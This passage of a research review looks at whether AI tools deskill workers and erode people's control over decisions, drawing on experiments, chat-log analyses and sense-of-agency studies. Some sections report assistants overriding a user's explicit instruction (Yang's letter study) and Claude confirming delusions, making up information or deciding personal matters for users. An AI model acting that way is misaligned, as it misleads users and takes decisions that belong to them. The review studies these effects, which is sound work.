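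*When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) summarises a stronger test, a three-month experiment in which Autor and colleagues (2026) chose at random which patent lawyers got AI. The AI improved the lawyers' drafting while they had it. On a later task without it, senior lawyers did better than the comparison group. Junior lawyers did no better on average, but more of them did either well or badly, which Autor and colleagues take to mean that AI sped up learning for some and replaced it for others. According to the AEA RCT Registry's *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, which appears to describe the same trial, two people independently graded each test.

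This is close to the opposite of deskilling. One possible reason is that senior lawyers can tell which parts of an AI draft are good and learn from them, while juniors may copy the good and the bad alike. But three months is short compared with a career, and the lawyers may have kept in practice by doing other work without the tool.

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied customer-support workers whose AI assistant sometimes went down. As Yao recounts, workers who had used the assistant handled chats faster during these outages than they had before they got it. Workers don't choose when a system fails, so this evidence is more convincing than a comparison of people who like AI with people who don't. It is still not a clean test of deskilling, because some of the improvement may come from ordinary experience, faster chats are not always better, and the workers who gained most from the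 assistant were beginners, who had the most left to learn.

Yao followed 10,419 competitive programmers, who are highly skilled but still improving, on Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. The site does not record who uses AI, so Yao looked for signs of it, such as solving more problems at the first attempt and making fewer quick corrections. A programmer who became more careful would leave similar signs. Among most users, those with stronger signs of AI use after ChatGPT's release gained about 18 fewer rating points, or roughly 6% of the average gain. Nobody supervises Codeforces contests, so some of those ratings may include help from AI.

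Yao could check some of these users against a contest that does exclude AI, the International Collegiate Programming Contest, whose finals take place in person under supervision. Among finalists who had started in the AI era, those whose practice had shifted further toward the signs of AI use were on teams that scored somewhat higher, though this might be chance (p = 0.055). Yao suggests that the qualifying rounds, which also ban AI, had already removed the people who let AI do their practice. That is plausible, but then the finalists show only that some people can use AI heavily and become very good, not that most people would.

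The evidence from older technologies is also mixed. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites pooled analyses of 79 and 54 classroom studies in which calculators improved students' skills. It also cites a study in which habitual GPS users had worse spatial memory, which declined faster over three years. Yao describes research in which chess players who trained with computers gained about 11 rating points a year, although the very best players did not improve. Someone playing against a chess computer still has to find her own moves, whereas someone who asks a coding assistant for a finished program doesn't practice writing one.

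### What the results have in common

The table leaves out how well people did while they had the AI.

| Study | Population | Comparison | Unaided result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | Nearly 1,000 high-school students | Practice with an open chatbot or without AI | Exam scores 17% lower |
| Bastani and colleagues | The same school | Practice with a hint-giving tutor or without AI | No detectable difference |
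| Shen and Tamkin | 52 developers new to a library | AI assistant or none | Quiz scores 17% lower |
| Liu and colleagues | 1,222 adults in three experiments | AI assistant or none | 0.20 to 0.45 standard deviations lower |
| Contractor and Reyes | 211 undergraduates | AI allowed or forbidden | 0.28 standard deviations higher, and 0.21 a week later |
| Budzyń and colleagues | 19 experienced endoscopists | Before or after AI arrived | Detection down from 28.4% to 22.4% |
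| Autor and colleagues | Patent lawyers | AI drafting tool or none | Seniors better, juniors no different on average |
| Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond | Customer-support workers | During outages or before they had AI | Faster |
| Yao | Competitive programmers who reached AI-free finals | Larger or smaller shift toward signs of AI use | Team scores somewhat higher among recent entrants |

There is fairly good evidence that using a tool that gives answers can leave learners less able to solve problems alone. The better-controlled experiments with large samples found a modest loss of around 0.2 standard deviations, but most of them lasted less than an hour, and nobody knows what a year of such use would do. The loss is avoidable, since students with a tutor that gave hints did not show it and the Middlebury students learned more with AI than without.

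The evidence that experienced workers lose skills is much weaker. It comes mainly from one study of 19 doctors, and the experiment with senior lawyers suggests the opposite. This evidence is too limited to support confident claims about whether AI is already deskilling professionals. Most of the workers in these studies had used AI for a few months at most, and their tools left much of the work to them. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less when AI agents carry out whole programming tasks, but they did not test this.

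None of the results in the table measures control. A Turkish student who fails an exam question because she doesn't know the maths still has complete control over her answer. The endoscopists decided where to look and what to remove, whether or not they had become worse at finding adenomas. The debugging questions come closest to measuring control, because someone who can't find a fault in a program has little reason to reject it. But Shen and Tamkin did not test whether developers in charge of an AI's work would let its faults through.

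### How to test whether experienced workers lose skill

Colonoscopy would be a good setting in which to settle the question for experienced workers, because most of the Polish study's weaknesses can be fixed. Researchers could recruit endoscopists who had never used AI and first test them on recordings of colonoscopies in which the adenomas are already known. This would give each doctor a starting score, Fan's K0, and ensure that everyone sees equally difficult patients. A test on recordings can't measure how carefully a doctor moves the camera, so the researchers would also need detection rates and withdrawal times from real procedures without AI.

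Researchers would then randomly choose half the doctors to get the AI tool immediately, and the other half would get it a year later. The waiting doctors would show how much skills change over a year without the tool. In Shen and Tamkin's early trials, between a quarter and a third of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. The waiting doctors would find that harder, because a hospital has to install the equipment.

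The researchers could also divide the doctors who have the tool, so that it marks suspicious spots as they appear for some doctors, and only after the doctor has finished looking at that stretch of bowel for others. Because nobody would choose which version to use, this would fairly test whether people keep their skills by doing the looking themselves.

The study would have to be far larger than the Polish one. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size d, by the usual standard of statistical significance, each group needs about

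n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

people. For an effect of 0.2, the size Bastani and colleagues found in students, that is 392 doctors in each group. The starting scores help, because they account for much of the difference between one doctor and another. If they correlate at 0.7 with the later scores, the number falls by about half, to 200 in each group. Comparing the two versions of the tool would take more.

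At the end of the year, all the doctors would take a new test of the same difficulty without AI. Those who had the tool would then work without it for two weeks and take another test. If they scored lower than the other doctors at first but caught up after the two weeks, they had only got out of the habit of looking carefully. If they were still behind, they had probably lost some of their skill.

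## Do people still make the decision when an AI advises them?

A test without the AI tool shows what a person can do alone, but not whether her judgment affects the decision when she uses the tool. She controls a decision only if a different judgment on her part would have changed it. Researchers can't change a person's judgment directly, so they vary the advice. They give many people the same question and randomly show some the right answer and others a wrong one.

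The gap in accuracy between the group given right advice and the group given wrong advice measures how much the advice determines people's answers. The gap is 0 points if people ignore the advice, because both groups do equally well, and 100 if they always copy it, because one group gets everything right and the other gets everything wrong. People who can tell good advice from bad will also show a small gap, because they accept the right answers and reject the wrong ones.

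### Following right and wrong advice

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, ran three experiments of this kind with 1,372 people in total. They used puzzles with an obvious but wrong answer. For example, a mug and a spoon cost £2.20 together, and the mug costs £2 more than the spoon. Many people say the spoon costs 20p, but it costs 10p.

In the first experiment, 359 people answered seven such questions in a university laboratory. A third had no AI. The others could ask ChatGPT inside the survey but didn't have to. For each question, hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short explanation. Everyone typed in their own final answer.

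People consulted the chatbot on just over half of the questions. They gave its answer 92.7% of the time when it was right and 79.8% of the time when it was wrong.

The second figure is easy to misread because people often reach the chatbot's wrong answers by themselves. People without AI got 54% of the questions wrong, so someone who ignored the chatbot could still have matched its wrong answers up to 54% of the time. The accuracy gap avoids this problem. When people consulted the chatbot, they were right 93% of the time if it was right and at most 20% of the time if it was wrong. That gap of more than 70 points means that on most of these questions, the chatbot's answer determined whether the person was right.

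The gap was smaller across all the questions, including those on which people didn't consult the chatbot. People got 71.0% right when the chatbot had the right answer and 31.5% right when it had the wrong one. People without AI got 45.8% right.

Shaw and Nave call this behaviour "cognitive surrender", meaning adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from "cognitive offloading", in which someone hands over part of a problem but keeps thinking about it. They count anyone who gave the chatbot's wrong answer as having surrendered. This probably overstates how often people stopped thinking, since it would include someone who worked through the chatbot's explanation and made the same mistake.

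### Time pressure, money and feedback

In the second experiment, Shaw and Nave gave about half of the 485 participants only 30 seconds per question. The time limit made people less accurate both with the chatbot (39% against 52%) and without it (33% against 47%). But it didn't make them follow wrong advice more often, which they did 72% of the time with the limit and 75% without it.

The time limit seems to have done its harm after people rejected a wrong answer. When Shaw and Nave combined the experiments, they found that people under time pressure who rejected a wrong answer usually gave another wrong one. The loan officer with sixty applications an hour may be in a similar position, able to distrust a recommendation but without the time to work out a better one.

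In the third experiment, some of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned after every question whether they had got it right. They still followed most of the wrong advice they saw, but they rejected 42% of it, compared with 20% for people without money or feedback. They also accepted right answers slightly more often (92% against 88%), so they hadn't just become more suspicious of all advice. The same people got both the money and the feedback, so the experiment can't show which helped.

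Some people resisted wrong advice better than others. People who said they trusted AI more were more likely to follow it when it was wrong. People who scored higher on a two-minute reasoning test were less likely to follow wrong advice in the first experiment, but not in the second. People who enjoy effortful thinking also did better on questions where the chatbot was wrong, perhaps mostly because they consulted it less. These are only correlations, so making people trust AI less might not make them better at spotting its mistakes.

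Access to the chatbot also made people more confident. In the first experiment, people with access rated their confidence at 77% on average, compared with 65% for people without AI, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. People who happened to receive more wrong answers from it were not significantly less confident. In the third experiment, people rated their confidence in each answer and were about as confident when the chatbot was wrong as when it was right.

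### When unreliable advice still helps

Even so, people in the first experiment did better with the chatbot than without it. Suppose the chatbot is right a fraction p of the time. Let U be people's accuracy without it, R their accuracy when it is right, and W their accuracy when it is wrong. The chatbot improves their average accuracy if

p·R + (1 − p)·W > U

which means that p must be greater than

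(U − W) / (R − W)

Based on the figures from the first experiment, a chatbot that was right about 36% of the time, or (45.8 − 31.5) / (71.0 − 31.5), would have left people no worse off on average.

| Experiment | Without AI (U) | AI right (R) | AI wrong (W) | AI must be right more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 36% |
| Third, no money or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 31% |
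| Third, money and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 53% |

The inputs for the first experiment are consistent with each other. When the chatbot had the right answer, people consulted it on 54% of questions and took its answer 93% of those times, so they got about 50% of all the questions right this way. If they got 46% of the questions right when they didn't consult it, that adds 21 points, for the observed total of 71%. But each input has a margin of error of about three points, so the true threshold could be anywhere from roughly 26% to 46%.

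The threshold of 36% is lower than people's own accuracy of 46%, so they must have had some ability to tell good advice from bad. Someone who copied every answer would be as accurate as the chatbot, so they would need it to be right 46% of the time to break even. The participants could break even with a less accurate chatbot because they rejected a fifth of its wrong answers and few of its right ones.

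People therefore need only a little discernment to benefit. If the chatbot were right 90% of the time, the formula predicts that they would get 67% right, 21 points more than without it. They would still accept four out of five of the wrong answers they saw, but their results would look like those of careful users.

The prediction assumes that U, R and W stay the same however reliable the chatbot is, but Shaw and Nave tested only a chatbot that was right about half the time. People might stop checking a very reliable chatbot, which would lower W, or notice that a very bad one is often wrong and stop asking it. The third experiment shows that these rates can change. People given money and feedback did so much better by themselves that the chatbot had to be right 53% of the time to help them. They got 63% right with it and 64% without it.

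### Is it a loss of control to follow a better adviser?

Much of this deference may be sensible. ChatGPT normally gets simple puzzles right far more than half the time, and the participants had no reason to suspect that the researchers had tampered with it. Shaw and Nave say that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational", and that deferring to a system with a better record can be the best strategy.

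The objection is a good defence of the participants' rationality, but a person can have excellent reasons to give up control. When a patient sensibly lets her surgeon choose the type of stitch, the surgeon still makes that decision. The patient controls whom she relies on, provided she would go elsewhere if she learned that the surgeon was incompetent. Similarly, the officer who has stopped reading files does not decide about the bakery, but she controls the bank's use of the scoring tool if she would drop it when its predictions got worse.

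So choosing to defer to an adviser preserves this broader control only if people rely less on one that does badly. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants answered 30 questions about subjects such as physics and probability, each with two possible answers. They then discussed five of the questions with an AI assistant, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers. In the first four conversations, the assistant argued for the right answer always, half the time or never, depending on the participant's group. The fifth conversation tested how much participants relied on the assistant after that.

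Jones and colleagues found that when people learned the correct answer after each conversation, an assistant that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, and one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without this feedback, the figures were 38% and 48% respectively, and the researchers treat the two assistants as equally persuasive. They also found that people usually relied heavily on the assistant from the start, and relied on it less only once they had evidence that it was wrong.

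The five-minute conversations gave people surprisingly little help in telling false claims from true ones. People resisted false claims more than true ones only if they had been very confident of their answer beforehand.

People can therefore defer to an AI and stay in charge of the arrangement, but only if they find out how its advice turned out. The loan officer gets this feedback late, if at all. Five conversations are not many, and someone who has used the same assistant for months may have learned its weaknesses in other ways.

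### Advice that was nearly always wrong

If an AI is usually right, using less independent judgment may just be an efficient division of labour. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tried to rule out this explanation by using a model, Step 3.5 Flash, that got nearly all the questions wrong. They asked about films, choosing visual details that are rarely described online, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. In five experiments with 3,132 people, participants were asked six such questions and could always decline to answer.

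In one experiment, people without AI declined to answer 44% of the questions, while people who could consult the AI declined 3%. In another, average confidence rose from 30% without AI to 76% with it. Across the three experiments that measured accuracy, people with no money at stake got 27.5% of the questions right without AI and 9.2% with it.

The fall in accuracy is the strongest evidence that people gave up control. If they had used the AI only when they had no idea of the answer, they would have got about as many questions right as without it. They must have replaced some right answers, which they knew or could have guessed, with the AI's wrong ones. Random assignment makes it likely that both groups remembered the films equally well, so forgetting is unlikely to explain the fall, and the AI affected whether people used what they knew.

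The fall in "I don't know" is harder to interpret. The researchers knew that the AI was nearly always wrong, but the participants didn't. When there is no penalty for a wrong answer, entering the AI's suggestion is at least as good as leaving the question blank. In three of the experiments, the researchers therefore paid some participants 10 cents for each right answer, deducted 10 cents for each wrong one and paid nothing for declining. Under those terms, answering earns money on average if someone is more than 50% likely to be right. Participants with AI were 74% confident on average, so answering was reasonable by their own estimate. But that estimate was much too high, since only 17% of their answers were correct.

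That mistake cost people money. People with AI got 17% of the questions right, declined 2% and got the other 81% wrong, which works out at a loss of about 6 cents per question, compared with about 1 cent for people without AI.

In the next experiment, reminding people before every question that money was at stake made them more careful. They consulted the AI on 4.5 of the six questions, down from 5.3, and got 16% right, up from 11%. They declined to answer 8% of the questions, up from 2% but still far below the 41% for people with money at stake and no AI. Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that AI changes people's willingness to suspend judgment rather than their capacity for it.

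In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically. Without money at stake, people declined only 1% of the questions, compared with 35% for people without AI. The drop was about as large when people had to ask for the advice. It is therefore doubtful that people chose all this deference, if choosing means deciding that the AI is a good source and then consulting it.

Marcoccia and colleagues do not know whether people would stop answering "I don't know" as readily if the AI were usually right. They also used only one type of question. Few people have strong views about a cartoon turtle's colour, and people may defend their own answers more firmly on subjects they care about.

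### Moral judgments and written actions

Many questions people want advice on have no agreed answer, so researchers can't compare right advice with wrong advice, but they can still measure whether people's judgments move toward the advice. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) reports that ChatGPT's advice influenced people's judgments about moral dilemmas even when ChatGPT gave no argument for it. The paper suggests that people facing a dilemma welcome any advice that relieves them of the decision.

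*Tailored to you* (Landes et al., 2026), however, varied how well an AI justified its moral advice and found that few people adopted advice with a bad justification. The two results are compatible. People may accept a bare recommendation because it gives them nothing to object to, while a bad argument gives them a reason to doubt the advice.

An AI can also affect an action after the person has decided on it. In *When History Overrides Intent*, Yang (2026; not the Yang of the gridworld experiment) studied assistants that use what they have learned about a user to override the user's latest instruction. In an experiment with 360 people, some participants had an assistant that wrote a letter asking for a suspension when it should have written a cancellation letter, and 75% of them sent it. Only 11 of those who sent it still said that they wanted to cancel, so most of the others had perhaps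 decided that they wanted a suspension. When the assistant openly resisted the instruction, fewer people sent a letter, but the letters they sent did what they had asked for.

Yang points out that someone can have the final choice over whether to use an AI's text without having control over the action. The 11 people had that choice and still sent a letter that didn't do what they wanted.

### What people ask for in ordinary conversations

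In experiments, researchers choose both the question and the advice. To find out how people use AI when nobody sets them a task, Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from 12 to 19 December 2025. They looked for signs of situational disempowerment, which by their definition affects a person's beliefs, value judgments or actions.

Two versions of Claude sorted the conversations, and no person read them. The smaller version first removed conversations with no bearing on the question, such as purely technical ones. The larger version then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for each type of disempowerment. For actions, a conversation counted as mild if the user asked for direction on something minor, such as whether to send a message now, and severe if the user handed over many decisions in different areas of life. For beliefs, it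 counted as severe if Claude confirmed a delusion or made up information.

Sharma and colleagues checked Claude's ratings against human ratings, and more than 95% were within one level. That is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, because a conversation that a person rated moderate would count as a match if Claude rated it severe. The first filter also missed about a tenth of the conversations it should have kept. The rates below are therefore approximate.

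Severe cases were rare, occurring in about 1 in 1,300 conversations for beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgments and 1 in 6,000 for actions, according to Anthropic's summary. Mild cases were much more common, occurring in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations.

The potential for disempowerment varied widely by subject. It was moderate or severe in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in about 5% each of those on health and those on society and culture. The rate was below 1% for software development, which came up in about 40% of all conversations. An overall average is therefore a poor estimate of the rate in conversations where people decide whether to trust a partner or see a doctor.

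In many of the worst cases, the users asked Claude to take over. Some repeatedly asked what to say to a romantic interest and got complete messages with instructions on when to send them. Others asked whether their partner was manipulative and accepted the verdict. According to Anthropic, people in these conversations usually gave up their judgment voluntarily, and Claude went along with it. This looks like chosen deference, but the users lacked the feedback that people in the experiments needed to defer well. Claude has only one side's account of a quarrel, which isn't enough to establish whether the partner really is manipulative, and the user may never find out either.

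### Potential harm and observed harm

These figures measure only the *potential* for disempowerment, because a transcript rarely shows what a person values or what she does afterward. Someone may send a break-up message exactly as Claude wrote it and lose nothing that matters to her, because she had spent months deciding to leave, wanted help only with the wording, and got a message that expressed what she meant.

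Sharma and colleagues therefore also looked for signs that the harm had happened, which they call "actualized" disempowerment. In 0.048% of conversations, or about 1 in 2,100, users had apparently adopted false beliefs, and often acted on them. In 0.018%, or about 1 in 5,600, users had taken actions that seemed to conflict with their values. Some had sent messages drafted by Claude, then came back and said things like "it wasn't me". The researchers found no clear cases of actualized harm to users' value judgments.

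They think these rates are probably a lower bound. A person who regrets sending a message may not return to the same conversation to say so, and a person who has adopted a false belief doesn't know it is false. Claude did this classification too, so some of the cases may be misclassified.

A rate per conversation also doesn't show how many people are affected. Someone who talks to Claude three times a day has about 1,100 conversations a year. If the severe cases involving beliefs were spread evenly, more than half of the people who use it that often would have one within a year. If a few people had hundreds of them, almost nobody else would be affected. Sharma and colleagues looked at each conversation separately, so they can't tell which is closer to the truth.

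### Approval ratings and the trend over time

Users can give a conversation with Claude a thumbs up or a thumbs down. In a sample of more than 500,000 rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a thumbs up more often than average. Users may have liked Claude's agreement and firm answers, or found its advice useful.

Users rated conversations below average when there were signs that they had acted against their values or made judgments that were not their own. This is partly a result of the method, because one of the signs was an expression of regret, and people who regret taking advice are unlikely to rate it highly. But users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs rated their conversations above average, so a company that relied on ratings to find such cases would probably miss them.

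Ratings also matter because developers have used people's preferences to train AI systems. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which predicts the answers people would prefer, on 360 invented prompts that invited disempowering replies. Choosing the replies it scored highest did not much change how common disempowering ones were. Training with this model might not make the problem worse, but it would not remove it.

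In the rated conversations, potential disempowerment became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, rising sharply around June 2025. Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 shortly before, but the rise continued over several months, and Sharma and colleagues do not attribute it to any single cause. The rate also rose within conversations about personal subjects, so an increase in the number of those conversations does not fully explain the trend.

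One possible explanation is that the AI got better at other things. In an invented example, 1,000 people rate a conversation in a month. Of these, 600 complain about broken code and 20, or 2%, have had a disempowering conversation. A better model then cuts the complaints about code to 100, which leaves 500 ratings. The same 20 conversations are now 4% of the total.

### Decisions with serious consequences

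None of this evidence directly measures control over a decision with serious consequences. The most that anyone in the film experiments could lose was 60 cents. A loan officer who approves a bad loan has to answer for it and, if she has time, can phone the applicant or ask a colleague before she decides. These differences could make her much more careful than the participants. But she may also have used the same tool for three years and rarely seen it make a mistake, and experiments that last less than an hour can't show how that affects her.

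Chat logs cover more serious subjects, but they don't show what people would have done if they had received different advice. If a woman asks Claude whether to leave her husband, Claude says yes, and she leaves, she may have made up her mind before she asked. More conversations of the same kind would have the same limitation.

A bank could come closer to measuring control in real work by randomizing the tool's recommendation on applications so borderline that the bank would accept either decision. If officers approved 90% of the applications marked "approve" and 15% of those marked "refuse", the recommendation would determine most of the decisions. But this would show only what officers do in close cases, where following the tool does little harm. They might check more carefully when the tool is badly wrong, and the bank couldn't test that on real customers without risking bad decisions.

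Researchers could not reasonably use this method to study decisions about having an operation or getting a divorce, because they would have to give people random advice about whether to go ahead.

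## Does feeling in control show that a person is in control?

Asking people whether they feel in control would be much easier than randomising the advice they get. The bank could leave its software alone if the loan officers said yes, and would know it had a problem if they said no.

Asking people how much control they feel is informative only if that feeling matches their actual control. There is some reason to doubt that it does, since access to a chatbot made people more confident even when half of its answers were wrong. But confidence in an answer is different from the feeling of having decided it. Psychologists have studied that feeling mostly with very simple tasks, such as steering a dot across a screen. An advantage of these tasks over real work is that the researchers wrote the program, so they know how much of the outcome the person caused.

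### Two measures of felt control

The obvious way to measure how much control people feel is to ask them to rate it after a task, for example from 1 to 9. In their review *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation*, Wen, Kuroki and Asama (2019) warn that people who notice several different conditions in an experiment tend to rate each one differently, even if they felt equally in control in all of them.

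The other measure, intentional binding, avoids asking about control. When people do something deliberately and it has an effect, they tend to judge the gap between the action and the effect as shorter than it was. If a machine moves their finger for them, the gap tends to seem longer. In the simplest version of the test, a person presses a button, hears a beep and estimates the gap in milliseconds. The error is

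error = estimated gap − actual gap

If the beep comes 400 milliseconds after the press and she estimates 360, her error is −40. If a machine pushes her finger down and she estimates 430 for the same delay, her error is +30. Researchers interpret the lower estimate as a sign of a stronger feeling of having caused the beep. People are bad at judging milliseconds, so researchers average many estimates.

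Psychologists disagree about what binding measures. According to the same review, it agrees with people's ratings in some studies but not in others. Wen, Kuroki and Asama suggest that binding may reflect how a perceived cause affects the perception of time, while ratings also draw on people's expectations and inferences.

*I did that! Measuring Users’ Experience of Agency in their own Actions* (Coyle, Moore and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment in which eighteen people caused a beep either by pressing a button or by tapping their own forearm. The beep always came 250 milliseconds later. Binding was 43 milliseconds for the button and 109 for the arm, and Coyle and colleagues conclude that people feel more agency when they tap their skin than when they press a button. Even if they do, tapping the arm gave them no more control over the beep, and perhaps slightly less, since the sensor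 on the arm could miss a few taps. A difference in binding therefore doesn't show a difference in control.

### When help makes people feel less in control

In a second experiment, Coyle and colleagues had 24 people move a mouse pointer from the centre of the screen to a target of their choice on the left or right. Hitting the target caused a beep, and participants estimated the time between the hit and the beep. The computer helped by pulling the pointer toward the nearest target, and the researchers set this help to none, mild, medium or high. At the high setting, the pointer travelled to the target by itself once the person had moved it out of the starting area.

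The average error was −17 milliseconds without help and −16 with mild help, then +10 with medium help and +5 with high help. Only the change from mild to medium help was statistically significant. Coyle and colleagues suggest that a computer may be able to help people up to a tipping point without reducing their sense of agency. The evidence for this is modest, because people's estimates varied far more than the 26-millisecond difference between mild and medium help.

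In pilot studies, many people did not notice that the mild and medium settings differed. In the main experiment, participants' comments suggest they knew they were getting help at all three settings. So people who knew about the mild help still showed as much binding as people working alone.

Whether the participants' feelings of control were accurate depends on whether control means choosing the target or guiding the pointer, though binding doesn't match either very well. They never lost control over the target, because they chose it at every setting and the computer took them to the one they had chosen. They did lose some control over the pointer's path, but that loss began with mild help, before binding changed.

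Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, found a closer match. Thirteen people with no particular expertise in flying supervised a simulated aircraft, and had to change its heading when another aircraft appeared in its path. The experiment had four levels of automation:

- The person chose a new heading, entered it with a scroll wheel and pressed a button to put it into effect.
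- The computer chose the heading, and the person entered it and pressed the button.
- The computer chose and entered the heading, and the person only pressed the button.
- The computer did everything while the person watched.

After a delay of between 0.75 and 2.25 seconds, a message showed whether the aircraft had avoided the conflict. People estimated the delay, and after each block of nine trials they rated how strongly they had caused the manoeuvre. With each step up in automation, the delay seemed longer and the ratings fell. Within individuals, longer estimates were closely associated with lower ratings, with an average correlation of −0.84, although each correlation rests on only four points.

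At three of the four levels, the person's last action was the same button press, but she felt less responsible for the result when the computer had made the earlier choices. This is encouraging for a bank that wants to rely on its officers' feelings, because an officer who only clicks "approve" might also notice that she isn't deciding much.

But the four levels were obviously different from one another, and people tend to spread out their ratings when that is the case. This tendency is less likely to explain the time estimates. The estimates are weaker evidence at the highest level, though, because people had no button press to judge from and timed the delay from a green light instead.

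### When people feel more control than they have

*The Sense of Agency during Continuous Action* (Wen, Yamashita and Asama, 2015) reports the opposite result. Seventeen students used the left and right arrow keys to steer a moving dot into a square as quickly as they could. The dot responded after 100, 400 or 700 milliseconds, and the longer delays made it hard to steer. In half of the trials, every key press took effect. In the other half, once the dot was heading roughly toward the square, the computer ignored any key press that would have turned it away.

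With this help, the students reached the square faster at the two longer delays, even though the computer ignored 44% of their key presses at one delay and 50% at the other. They also rated their control higher than when the computer acted on every press. At the shortest delay, the help changed neither their speed nor their ratings. Only one student noticed that the computer was ignoring many key presses.

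Wen and colleagues put the loss of actual control at about 42% on average. If the ignored presses were mistakes, the computer was helping the students reach the square, as they intended, and they were right to feel more in control. But if a student had decided halfway to steer for another corner, the computer would have ignored many of her attempts to turn away. By the test of whether a different judgment would have changed the outcome, she had less control than before. She had no reason to find this out as long as she was still trying to reach the square.

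Wen and colleagues think that people in such tasks expect to do well if they are in control, so when they do well they conclude that they were in control. In the study's statistical model, the help raised the ratings only by improving performance. When the dot responded almost at once, people could compare each press with what the dot did, and they seem to have relied less on this inference.

People may make the same inference even when they know better. Wen and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Metcalfe and Greene, in which people moved a box along a track to catch falling letters. When the game counted near misses as catches, players' scores and sense of control both rose, although they knew that much of the improvement was not their doing. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* (2022), a review of how people interact with machines, reports the same general pattern.

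Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada (2021), in *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency*, looked for the point at which the feeling gives out. Sixty people, in two experiments, used a joystick to keep a cursor on the centre of a moving bar. Without telling them, the computer reduced their errors by a fixed share, a, so that

error on screen = (1 − a) × the person's own error

At 90% automation, for example, someone who was 100 pixels off the centre would see the cursor only 10 pixels off. People rated their control higher with 33% automation than with none. Their ratings at 80%, 85% and 90% did not differ significantly from those for full manual control, and did not fall below them until 95%. Their ratings of their own performance stayed well above the manual level, even with full automation.

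The experiment also included settings in which the computer made people's errors bigger. When it enlarged them by 66%, every hand movement still affected the cursor, but people rated their control no differently, on average, from when the cursor ignored the joystick and followed the bar by itself. Poor results seem to have made people feel they had about as little control as when they had no influence at all.

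Even a decorative response to an action can give people some feeling of control. In an experiment by Nakashima and Kumada (2022), *Task-irrelevant object response to action enhances the sense of agency*, people pressed a key to stop a moving circle near a goal. The researchers told them that in most trials the circle would stop automatically, whatever they did. In half of those automatic trials, the circle flashed white when they pressed the key, and people then felt more strongly that they had stopped it. A bank's software could have a similar effect if it showed a green tick every time an officer clicked on a loan application that the tool had already decided.

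Vantrepotte, Chambon and Berberian (2023), in *The reliability of assistance systems modulates the sense of control*, call the difference between the aircraft and dot experiments an apparent contradiction. They suggest that the finding of Ueda and colleagues could explain it, because help may improve results enough to raise felt control up to some level of automation, and reduce it beyond that. The tasks also differed in what people could see. In the aircraft experiment, the computer took over whole steps, and people could easily tell that they were no longer doing them. In the dot and joystick experiments, people steered throughout, and the computer made corrections they couldn't see.

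AI tools at work can take either form. If a scoring tool fills in the decision before the loan officer opens the file, she can see that it has done so. If the software changes which applications reach her without her knowing, she works through her list as usual, and when most of the loans do well, she may credit her own judgment. The recruiter who did not notice that an AI system had changed the rubric for judging applicants may have been in that position.

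### A small adjustment

People also accept a tool more readily if they have some say in what it does, even very little. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, asked people to forecast real high-school students' percentiles on a maths test. A student at the 60th percentile had done better than about 60% of students. Accurate forecasts earned a bonus. Before they began, people chose between making their own forecasts and using those of a statistical model, which the researchers told them was off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

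In the first experiment, with 288 people, 32% chose the model when they could not change its forecasts, compared with 76% when they could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles. The second experiment, with 816 people, varied how much they could change the forecasts.

| Largest change allowed | Share who chose the model | Average change by those who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | None |
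| 2 percentiles | 68% | 1.3 percentiles |
| 5 percentiles | 71% | 2.6 percentiles |
| 10 percentiles | 71% | 5.0 percentiles |

Forecasters could move each of the model's forecasts by only two percentiles. If the model put a student at the 60th percentile and a forecaster was sure he belonged at the 80th, she could enter 62 at most. Even if she moved every forecast by the full amount, her average error could change by no more than two percentiles. Her bonus changed by ten cents for every five percentiles of average error, so her adjustments could raise or lower it by ten cents at most. Being allowed to make them still raised the share of people choosing the model by about 20 percentage points.

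Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people wanted some control over the forecasts, but not necessarily more. However, they measured which option people chose, not how much control people felt. Someone might choose the adjustable model simply because she thought her adjustments would improve it. In a third experiment, being able to adjust the model made people more satisfied with the process, and they were about as satisfied when adjustments were limited to 10 percentiles as when there was no limit.

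The forecasters who could adjust the model used it more, so their forecasts were more accurate and they earned more. A bank could use the same method with less benefit to its officers. If it let them move each score by two points, they might accept a tool that they would otherwise have refused. They would then have real control over the few applications within two points of the cut-off, and almost none over the rest.

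### Telling a computer what to do

An officer who sets lending criteria gives the computer an instruction to act on later, rather than steering it. Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026) studied a very small version of this in two online experiments, reported in *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*.

The analysis of the second, more realistic experiment covered 47 people, who played a game in which a ghost moved left or right to gain or lose points. The player pressed a key, a computer voice said "left" or "right", and then the ghost moved. In some rounds the player chose the direction with an arrow key and the computer repeated it, while in others the player pressed the space bar and the computer picked a direction at random.

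Players showed binding between their key press and the computer's voice, but not between the voice and the ghost's movement. Whether they had chosen the direction made no detectable difference to either result, but it made a large difference to what they said when the researchers asked them outright. They mostly said that they had caused the movement if they had chosen its direction, and that they had not if they had pressed the space bar.

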